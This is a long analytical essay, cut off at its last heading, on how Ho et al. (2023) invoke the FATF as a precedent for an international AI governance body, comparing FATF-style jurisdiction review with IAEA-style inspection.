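# Financial standard-setting bodies in "International Institutions for Advanced AI" (Ho et al., 2023)

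## What do Ho and colleagues propose, and where do financial bodies appear in it?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four international institutions that might be useful and compares each with existing organizations. It uses "advanced AI" to mean highly capable, general-purpose systems. One of the four institutions, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards for these systems, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The only financial body among its precedents is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental group that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

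The paper has eleven authors, five of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two leading AI developers whose own products would be subject to the proposed standards. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and Ho announced the paper on the company's website on 11 July 2023, in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, was also an independent contractor for OpenAI. The other six gave academic affiliations: Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal at Oxford, Allison Carnegie at Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Margaret Levi at Stanford. Trager also belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization.

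Ho and colleagues argue for international action partly because the harms of AI can cross borders. Someone in one country can misuse a model that a firm built in another, so a state with good rules is still exposed to states without them. Rivalry makes this worse, because the geopolitical value of AI gives governments a reason to regulate lightly. They also argue that developers may hold back exports to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

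Ho and colleagues use these problems to derive eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting AI safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and distributing access to it. The other four concern rulemaking and enforcement: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and the models themselves. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early standards work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but little implementation support, oversight or certification.

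They then group the functions into four institutional models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to assess what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, assist states in meeting them and possibly monitor whether they do.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced systems and widen access to them, especially for societies that commercial development serves poorly.
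- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access for technical safety work on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

These are idealized types. Existing organizations could fill the roles, and one organization could fill several. Ho and colleagues do not argue that their grouping is the most promising.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

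The paper discusses financial regulation only in its second model. Ho and colleagues give this Organization two objectives, and say that the weight given to each should depend on the problem the Organization has to address.

The first is to internationalize and harmonize AI regulation. A common standard saves each national regulator from having to work out which safety rules it needs, puts some normative pressure on governments to adopt them, and makes later international frameworks easier to build. Implementation support helps states establish and maintain the regulation. Ho and colleagues also see a benefit for trade, since similar rules reduce friction at borders. They say future regulations may limit access to powerful AI in places with inadequate governance, in which case helping a state meet the standard would also help it get the technology.

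The second objective, monitoring compliance, matters where states have incentives to undercut each other's commitments. A government that could gain by relaxing its own rules has reason to suspect its rivals of doing so, and a published standard does not remove that suspicion. Ho and colleagues write that the Organization would set standards and assist with them, but only "perhaps" monitor compliance.

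### The four mentions of the FATF

The FATF appears in four passages, all of them about this Organization, and in one entry in the bibliography.

The earliest mention of a financial body is in a footnote to the executive summary, where Ho and colleagues invite comparison between their proposed Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the FATF. They name the three bodies without saying what they have in common. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, audits how well its 193 member states oversee aviation safety and security, but does not audit airlines or airports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and facilities under agreements with states.

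In discussing the first objective, Ho and colleagues cite the FATF, ICAO and the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as examples of bodies that similarly set standards and support their implementation.

For the second objective, Ho and colleagues group the FATF with ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the safety, security and environmental performance of shipping, as bodies that monitor jurisdictions. These bodies check whether a government has adopted the recommended regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The FATF does this through mutual evaluations, in which assessors from other countries review one country. Ho and colleagues rank monitoring jurisdictions as more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than IAEA-style inspections of data centers.

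The last mention comes in a passage on why states would take part. Ho and colleagues write that many states, including states that are not full members, adopt FATF standards because they see them as in their own interests. They cite a 2008 memorandum from the FATF's own secretariat to the UK Parliament, the only source on the FATF in their bibliography.

These passages give little support for treating the FATF as a precedent. In three of the four, the FATF is one name in a list of three, and the argument would hold without it because ICAO is in all three lists. Only the sentence on participation makes a claim about the FATF in particular, and it is soon followed by a more concrete mechanism from ICAO, in which states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" does not recount the FATF's history or explain how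 its reviews work.

Ho's short accounts of the paper do not mention the FATF. The DeepMind announcement mentions ICAO, CERN and the IAEA as common analogies. Ho's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which has the same title as the paper (Ho, 2023), mentions only the IAEA and CERN.

The comparison became more prominent afterwards. Three of the eleven authors, Trager, Carnegie and Ho, also worked on a follow-up that September, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states' jurisdictions instead of individual firms. In GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, they named ICAO, the IMO and the FATF as models for the organization, the same three bodies as in the earlier passage on monitoring. More recently, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*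 (2026) condensed Ho and colleagues' proposal to a standards and monitoring organization "analogous to the IAEA or FATF". That summary gives the FATF a larger role than it has in the original and pairs it with the IAEA, though Ho and colleagues distinguish the two bodies' methods.

### The financial bodies that the paper leaves out

Two other financial bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), would be obvious candidates for a paper about international standards, but the paper doesn't name either, even in its footnotes or references. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for bank regulation and is best known for its rules on how much capital banks must hold. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters.

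The term "soft law" is also absent. It means international standards that are not legally binding but that states may still adopt and be judged by. All three financial bodies set standards of this kind. The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner, who wrote the chapter on them in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), contrasts them with organizations that states create by treaty, such as the World Bank. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force". The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, and Skinner points out that the FATF's mandate of the same year has the same wording.

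Unlike the FATF, ICAO, the IMO, the ITU and the IAEA all rest on treaties. Ho and colleagues list the FATF with them, grouping organizations by what they do and setting aside the legal force behind it. That is reasonable in a paper about functions, but a reader cannot tell from these precedents whether the standards of an Advanced AI Governance Organization would bind anyone.

The FATF resembles the other two financial bodies in legal status and method. All three rely on national authorities to put their standards into effect, and all three have their members review one another. The Basel Committee even expects its members to bring its standards into domestic law by an agreed date, and it checks how consistently they have done so. The Committee would illustrate the two objectives, as Ho and colleagues describe them, about as well as the FATF does.

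The three bodies differ in subject and reach. Skinner describes the FATF's focus as "risk-specific rather than industry-specific". It pursues illicit money wherever it goes, whether into a bank, a crypto exchange, a building or a painting. The Basel Committee deals with the soundness of banks, and when admitting members it considers how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability. Skinner counts 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The FSB looks for weaknesses across the financial system and tries to keep standard-setters from overlapping or leaving gaps. Its members include finance ministries, central banks, regulators and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee, but the member list in its charter, as amended in 2018, does not include the FATF.

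The FATF has nearly 40 members, but its mandate includes promoting its standards in all countries, through a network of regional bodies, and engaging with jurisdictions that it considers high-risk or uncooperative. So of the three bodies, Ho and colleagues use the one with the widest ambitions. Skinner reports that the FATF has had more trouble than the Basel Committee in securing compliance, partly because money laundering happens in many more places than host large international banks, under governments that vary widely in capacity and will.

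Omitting the FSB, by contrast, leaves Ho and colleagues without an example of regulators who themselves watch for new dangers and then assign the work of writing rules. Part of the FSB's work is to look for risks that no existing rule covers. In the 2023 paper, the nearest equivalent to this role belongs to the Commission on Frontier AI, whose precedents are all scientific panels on climate, biodiversity and the ozone layer. Neither the paper nor Ho's two summaries explains why the team chose these precedents over others.

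### How far standards alone can reach

Ho and colleagues summarize their scheme in a table that shows how the eight functions relate to four objectives. The Organization, which the table calls an "Advanced AI Governance Agency", is listed under rulemaking and enforcement. The entries for the four functions in that group are as follows.

| Objective | Set standards | Support implementation | Monitor compliance | Control inputs |
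|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading beneficial technology | No | No | No | No |
| Harmonizing regulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ensuring safe development and use | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Managing geopolitical risk factors | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Standard setting contributes to two of the four objectives, harmonization and safe development. For geopolitical risk, the paper marks standards and implementation support "No" and monitoring and control of inputs "Yes". If governments agree on a test for dangerous capabilities, a government that wants to regulate well but does not know how can use it. But the test does not show a government whether a rival is skipping it to get ahead. A body that only sets standards can therefore help willing states regulate competently and consistently, but it cannot by itself make competing states keep an agreement.

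The FATF is not such a body, since it also reviews countries, so the last row does not rule it out. But a "Yes" in the monitoring column does not show that such reviews would be enough, because the column covers every kind of monitoring, from a state's report on itself to the inspection of a data center. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues call adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult", though they think a regime for smaller-scale rivalries may be feasible.

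The second row fits financial practice less well. Ho and colleagues mark monitoring as "No" for harmonizing regulation, but the FATF, the Basel Committee and the FSB all try to harmonize national rules, and all of them monitor. Skinner explains that if a few jurisdictions are lax, risky or unlawful business moves there, which makes the efforts of the others much less effective. The Basel Committee monitors its members partly to keep a "level playing field" among international banks. If AI developers can move their work as easily as banks move money, an organization that set out only to harmonize regulation would soon have to monitor it too.

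## Why do states follow FATF standards, and would the same reasons hold for AI?

The one reason Ho and colleagues give for the spread of FATF standards is that many states, including non-members, see them as in their own interests. If that is the whole explanation, an AI organization would need little power. It could publish sensible standards, help states apply them and expect most governments to follow them.

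The Secretariat memorandum that they cite for this went to the House of Lords European Union Committee, which launched an inquiry into EU and international cooperation against money laundering and terrorist financing in January 2009 (UK Parliament, *Money laundering inquiry launched*, 2009). The Committee also wanted oral evidence from a senior Secretariat official, but did not get it. The UK Government explained in *Money laundering and the financing of terrorism* (2009) that the Secretariat's general policy was not to pronounce on policy or appear before legislative committees. The claim therefore comes from an interested party that the Committee could not question, and it predates February 2010, when the FATF published the first of its present lists of deficient countries.

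### From recommendation to list

The FATF's standards are 40 Recommendations for countries, such as making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are.

In a mutual evaluation, assessors grade a country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they compare its laws with each Recommendation and rate them from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", such as banks reporting suspicious transactions and courts convicting people who finance terrorism. A country with compliant laws can therefore still score badly on effectiveness. The current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, gives effectiveness more weight than earlier rounds did (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Inter-American Development Bank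 working paper, 2026).

The FATF will evaluate the United Kingdom in 2027, with an on-site visit expected in August. Before the visit, a scoping note sets out the assessors' focus, and other governments and civil society groups can submit evidence. The Joffe Trust, in *Independent Evidence and the UK's 2027 FATF Mutual Evaluation* (2026), urges outsiders to do so because the Treasury is already collecting data from regulated firms to show the British system at its best.

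A country with a certain number of failing grades becomes eligible for listing, though the FATF first gives it time to improve, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. A country on the grey list has committed to an action plan to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates. The black list is for the most serious cases, in which the FATF calls on other governments to act.

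The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later it judged that Monaco had substantially completed its action plan, but it still had to confirm the reforms on site, as Tanti reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). None of the four is a FATF member. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had listed 22 jurisdictions in June, so with no reported additions, 18 remain. One of them is Vietnam, which the FATF put on notice for slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

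The black list still has three countries. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar it asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions.

The FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence for countries on its grey list. It says that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers, and it wants banks to weigh the risk of each case. National authorities sometimes go further. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), repeats that the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence, but encourages firms to consider grey-listing in their risk assessments. Britain required firms to apply enhanced due diligence to countries it designated as high-risk, and in 2022 the Government decided to follow the FATF's grey list automatically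 when designating them. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), a member of the House of Lords objected that Britain was giving the decision away to another organization.

### How banks turn a list into pressure

In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), Morse explains how such a mild label can change national law. In her account, regulators in the large financial centers fine banks that fail to check their customers. In the UCLA Burkle Center talk, she put these fines at close to $2 billion for 2021. Banks therefore need a cheap way to recognize risky customers, and they commonly consider which country a customer comes from or sends money to. The FATF list is easy to put into a bank's risk model. Banks then delay payments to and from listed countries, charge more for them or stop handling them. This hurts banks in the listed country, so they press their government for stricter regulation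 to get the country off the list.

Morse tested part of this account by tracking which countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. After 60 months, the probability that a country had such a law was close to 100% if the FATF had listed it and about 25% if it had not. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. They had also started further behind, as none of them had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed.

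These figures are good evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that banks are the reason. The FATF tells each listed country what it must fix to get off the list, and a government might comply out of embarrassment alone. Two of Morse's other findings are more direct evidence of the banks' influence. The countries that complied fastest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks changed little when the FATF first listed the country but fell steeply when it threatened a harsher listing, while the remittance industry lobbied for reform. Türkiye also lost foreign lending, but the FATF had threatened to suspend its membership too, so the effect of the banks is hard to separate from the effect of that threat.

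Economists have looked for the same effect in the movement of money. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, review earlier studies by Kudrle, by Balakina and colleagues, by Collin and colleagues, and by Morse, whose article is *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). They then add their own estimate. The results vary a good deal:

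| Study | Data | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on cross-border bank flows |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | 126 countries, 29 of them listed, 2000–2015 | No significant effect on bank inflows |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly payments on the SWIFT bank messaging network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
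| Morse (2019) | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows lower by about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Banking and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the disagreement comes from method. Annual figures can hide a short dip. Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data and saw inflows drop at the listing and then recover. They concluded that most of the decline was genuine, rather than a shift into informal channels. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from any adjustment banks had made during the evaluation, which may be one reason their estimate is so much smaller. They add that results in this field are sensitive to how researchers choose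 the sample and define a listing.

Judging by the newer studies, grey-listing probably costs a country some foreign money, but nobody has established how much. Morse's estimate rests on only ten listed countries. The pressure on governments may not depend on the exact figure, though, since a finance minister who expects a loss has a reason to act before it happens.

### Whose interest?

The two accounts can both be true, because a listing changes what is in a government's interest. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might say it has little financial crime and does not need strong laws against it. Once foreign banks treat a listing as a warning, Fiji has a reason to pass those laws whatever it thinks of them. Its government could then truthfully say it adopted the standards in its own interest.

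The accounts differ over what would happen without the list, and the history supports Morse's. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments broadly agreed that terrorist financing was a serious threat, but this shared concern did not produce fast adoption by itself. Many of the laws that followed had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. By 2015, with the lists in place, more than 100 did. Other things also changed in those years, and about a quarter of the unlisted countries passed strong laws too, some perhaps from conviction and others to stay off the list.

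Morse also casts doubt on the claim about non-members. Most of them belong to the FATF's regional bodies. In the UCLA Burkle Center talk, she described an "early coercive process" behind those bodies, in which countries with no say in the standards learned that they had to comply anyway. Ho and colleagues' sentence is accurate, but it leaves out this coercion, which is the part of the FATF's method that an AI organization would find hardest to copy.

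### Passing laws and getting results

Nearly every country now has laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, but enforcement is much less consistent. The FATF reported in its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) that 69% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing.

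Some countries also return to the list, which shows that leaving it does not guarantee a working system. The FATF removed Algeria in February 2016, put it back in October 2024 and removed it again in June 2026 after an on-site visit (FATF, 2026). Panama has also returned to the list. A second listing does not prove that a country's system got worse, because the FATF started grading effectiveness in the meantime, and a country that once passed on its laws could now fail on results.

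The effect on crime is harder to determine. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but she warns that their governments may also have been taking other measures. There are no good data on the amount of money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure and are not evidence of less money laundering.

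The list also doesn't rank countries by how much dirty money they handle. In a July 2023 House of Lords debate (*Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (High-Risk Countries) (Amendment) Regulations 2023*, Parallel Parliament, 2023), one member complained that British rules required enhanced due diligence for Gibraltar but not for Russia, whose FATF membership was suspended because of the war in Ukraine. Morse makes a similar point about the United States, whose financial system is so large that even a small criminal share would be a great deal of money.

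An AI organization could have the same problem. It might persuade a hundred governments to require safety tests for advanced models and still not know whether the tests were any good or whether anyone acted on the results.

### Who would play the banks' part for AI?

Morse's 2019 article sets two conditions for this kind of market pressure. The international organization must be a credible judge of state policy, and the countries it monitors must compete for something the market supplies. Ho and colleagues suggest several incentives for joining an AI regime: agreement on the risks, financial and technical support, access to AI or computing power, and import restrictions. They do not discuss which companies, if any, would do the work banks do for the FATF.

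If governments agreed on the risks, they would adopt the standards because they believed in them, without any intermediary. This is the Secretariat's account of the FATF. But the years after 2001 suggest that many laws can remain weak even when governments agree on the risks. There was also less agreement about AI to begin with. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found significant disagreement about its risks even among experts.

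Donors would provide financial and technical support. They can reward a government, but they do no business with it that they could withdraw. This support would help a country that wants to regulate AI but lacks the staff. A rich country with leading AI developers can pay for its own regulators, so the support would matter much less to it.

Access to AI or computing power is closer to the FATF's case. Cloud providers, chipmakers and AI developers sell things that countries want, and Ho and colleagues point out that cloud computing and the semiconductor supply chain are concentrated in a few countries. If their home governments fined them for supplying customers without proper checks, these companies could start to behave like banks. They would then want a simple measure of country risk, and an AI organization's list could provide one.

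The effect may be weaker for AI, however. A global bank gives up little profit when it leaves a small, risky country, whereas a chipmaker told to avoid a large market would have a strong reason to lobby against the listing. A cloud provider can also see how much computing power each customer uses, so it has less need for a country-wide label. Morse describes a German company that sells software for judging the risk of individual foreign banks, which would make the country list less important even in banking. And if governments decided who could buy chips, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already do through export controls on China, a listing would amount to an official sanction. The FATF's members have mostly avoided the political consequences of imposing sanctions by leaving the decision to banks.

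Import restrictions would best reproduce the last step in Morse's account. If governments refused AI products from countries that the organization had not certified, developers in those countries would lose foreign customers and might press their own governments to meet the standard. This incentive is also the most likely to influence a country that has its own chips and models. But the importing countries would also have to give up useful products, and a ban would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download.

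The largest difficulty in using FATF's approach for AI is that it would put the least pressure on the countries that may matter most. FATF pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them, and Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows falls mainly on emerging and developing economies. Ho and colleagues say that it may be particularly important for AI governance to apply to countries whose firms are at the frontier, but those countries supply the technology that others would threaten to withhold.

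Companies might also punish the wrong countries, or punish them for too long. Morse reports that Nauru and, for a while, Vanuatu lost all their international banking relationships. The FATF has told banks not to cut off customers wholesale. Lagarda and Verastegui find that countries recover only 40–70% of the lost flows after they leave the grey list. If AI companies responded to a list as banks have, the countries least able to meet the standards could lose access to advanced AI first and be slow to get it back, although Ho and colleagues hope that implementation support will widen access.

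## How does FATF-style review compare with IAEA-style inspection?

The FATF assesses governments rather than looking for individual money launderers, and an AI organization modeled on it would likewise not look for individual dangerous models. The usual alternative is the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Ho and colleagues place both methods on a scale from less to more intrusive.

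### The scale of intrusiveness

Self-reporting is at the low end of the range of oversight, as when governments report on their own compliance with the Paris Agreement on climate change. For AI, this could include registering large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce a model. Reviews of jurisdictions by bodies like the FATF, ICAO and the IMO are in the middle. Detecting and inspecting large data centers is at the high end, and Ho and colleagues call this "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards".

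"International Institutions for Advanced AI" ranks monitoring methods, including FATF-style review and IAEA-style inspection, by intrusiveness but doesn't choose one. It reports that "some observers" have asked whether AI needs the most intrusive kind, and leaves the question open. Its only general claim is that states may find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

That trade-off is hardest to manage in agreements that limit what states themselves do with AI, such as arms control treaties. A government may refuse to join if it fears that others will cheat in secret, but stricter inspection may make it fear that inspectors will expose its own secrets to adversaries. Ho and colleagues suggest that large projects may be easier to track because advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, and that automated monitoring might examine a training run closely without giving its secrets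 away. But states would probably have to negotiate such measures, and Ho and colleagues call negotiations over verification "always fraught", noting that they were difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

Computing power may also become less useful to track. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training a model that needs a conspicuous data center today would cost a hundredth as much in four years.

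### How IAEA safeguards work

Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of the material. Inspectors visit the facilities to check the declarations, and they interview scientists and other employees, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on the model for today's inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after founding the IAEA in 1957.

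The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives IAEA inspections much of their force. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards and promise not to acquire such weapons. It also restricts its parties' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with safeguards.

| | FATF mutual evaluation | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What is inspected | A country's laws and how well its authorities enforce them | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it |
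| Who inspects | Assessors from other countries | The IAEA's own inspectors |
| What access they have | Laws, official data, outside evidence and a visit to the country | Declarations, accounts, visits to facilities and interviews with staff |
| Legal basis | A mandate that creates no legal obligations | Agreements with states, backed by the NPT |
| What follows a violation | Poor ratings, possible listing and pressure from foreign banks | Possible referral to the United Nations Security Council |

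The IAEA has the stronger powers in every row of the table, but two features of its system would cause problems if used for AI. The first is that inspectors who check declarations can miss what a state does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had secret nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA then began to consider intelligence from national agencies. To protect that intelligence, it restricted access to a few staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches.

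The NPT requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. An AI regime that copied this rule exactly would inspect the countries that are behind and exempt the leaders, which matter most.

### One rule at three levels

Suppose an agreement required a risk assessment before any training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which Belfield describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Belfield suggests a similar national rule, under which a developer might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Now suppose someone in a member state starts such a run without an assessment. The violator could be a private firm hiding the run from its government, or the government itself, in a secret military program.

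With self-reporting, other states learn only what the government knows and chooses to tell them. The government will report that everyone is complying whether a firm has deceived its regulator or the government itself is the violator, and outsiders could not tell whether the report was made in good faith.

FATF-style assessors would ask whether the country's law requires the assessments and whether its regulator enforces the law. They could check how many assessments the regulator has received, whether it inspects data-center records and whether it has ever punished anyone. They might well find that the regulator cannot detect an unreported run. They would probably not discover the firm's run unless the regulator already had a record of it. They might also come too late, since the FATF's current round will last nearly six years and a large training run takes months. If the government were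 the violator, the review could give false reassurance, because a government that regulates its firms strictly but exempts its own laboratory would get good marks.

Inspectors at the data center could compare the firm's declared jobs with the chips' power use and network traffic. If a large run were missing from the declaration, they could ask what it was and where its risk assessment was. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this work into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers. The same inspection could expose the government's run if that run took place at a known site. Refusing to let inspectors in would itself be grounds for suspicion, as it is in nuclear non-proliferation. But if the government had built a data center in secret, the inspectors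 would be in the position IAEA inspectors were in with Iraq, and other states would need intelligence, chip records or a whistleblower to find it.

FATF-style review of jurisdictions is better at exposing weak governments than dishonest ones. IAEA-style inspection can expose both if inspectors know where to look. Baker and colleagues warn that neither method settles whether the rule itself addresses the danger.

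### A plan to certify jurisdictions

In their 2023 follow-up, Trager and colleagues worked out the middle level of the scale in detail. Their International AI Organization would develop minimum standards with national regulators, and each government would oversee its own firms. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. The assessment would probably resemble the FATF's grading of effectiveness.

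The standards could require three kinds of license:

- for developing and deploying models that take more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations
- for the firms that train such models
- for data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialized chips.

Data centers could not provide computing power to unlicensed firms or projects and would have to account for the chips they bought. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the Organization to monitor its firms, but would still impose any penalties itself.

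Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban AI products whose supply chains included an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to it. Trager and colleagues also consider making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and each government would prefer to leave it to others. If the punishment were already in every member's law, it would apply unless a government found the will to block it. However, fewer governments might agree to join under this condition, and the arrangement could collapse if one large market left.

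The design borrows its assessment method from the FATF, but its enforcement is closer to that of aviation and shipping. The FATF relies largely on banks to act on its lists, while under this design governments would act through trade law.

Trager and colleagues explain that ICAO only audits states and publishes the results, while national authorities decide who may fly in. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, makes its own assessment of whether a country meets ICAO standards, and it can bar that country's airlines. Britain also made its own decision in 2015 to stop flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt, after a Russia-bound airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Ho and colleagues therefore misdescribe the aviation precedent when they refer to states that ban flights from jurisdictions without "ICAO-certification", as if ICAO issued a certificate that gave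 airlines access to foreign airspace. The proposed AI organization would have a power that ICAO lacks, because it would issue the certificate on which national trade bans depended.

Trager and colleagues prefer domestic regulators to international inspectors mainly to protect secrets. To judge whether a leading model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the developer trained it, and could pass that knowledge to a rival. They cite research suggesting that some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A home regulator can act as a "firewall" if it alone examines the firm. They also expect national regulators to respond faster than an international inspectorate that has to refer violations to the Security Council, a process they call highly politicized.

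The firewall would not protect everything, because the people who write the standards also need inside knowledge. To set a computing threshold, they have to know what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing, which a secret improvement in algorithms would change. Trager and colleagues suggest handling such information the way the IAEA handles intelligence. They also suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but admit that this might persuade fewer governments.

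Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense and intelligence. One reason is that private firms were building most of the leading systems. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Another is that governments were already discussing domestic rules, which an international regime could extend. Trager and colleagues also did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails. In the example above, their regime would apply to the firm but not to the secret military program. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but it would not reassure a government that mainly fears a rival's military.

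Ho et al. also offer evidence that regimes of this kind work, though it is not strong. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft presumably explain part of the drop. The share of countries complying with the FATF's Recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Ho et al. acknowledge that the effect on crime is uncertain.

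### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, that would monitor firms and data centers and might eventually inspect them. Belfield thinks this differs from certifying jurisdictions only in degree. The bigger difference is that the NPT backs the IAEA, while no non-proliferation regime backs the FATF, ICAO or the IMO. Belfield would create such a regime for AI through a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's safeguards.

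The contrast is accurate for the existing bodies, but it matters less for the plan of Trager and colleagues, which allows export controls on the same chips. The main difference is that their plan makes the controls optional. Both plans would also have the most influence over countries that import chips. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency would have no access to China, one of the countries its members most want to watch.

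Many writers reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common objection in them is that governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will show how serious the threat is. But such evidence may not be enough. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviewed, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

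Critics also say inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield answers that training is a physical process, even if the finished model is not. By 2030, one training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a good answer for training, but not for what happens afterwards. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

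A third objection is that the IAEA has struggled with enforcement. Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Both can be true, because an agency can detect a violation and still be unable to make the Security Council act.

Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself, and that old proposals for international control make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Both are good reasons to study the IAEA, but they don't justify modeling an AI institution on it.

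### Can states verify AI agreements yet?

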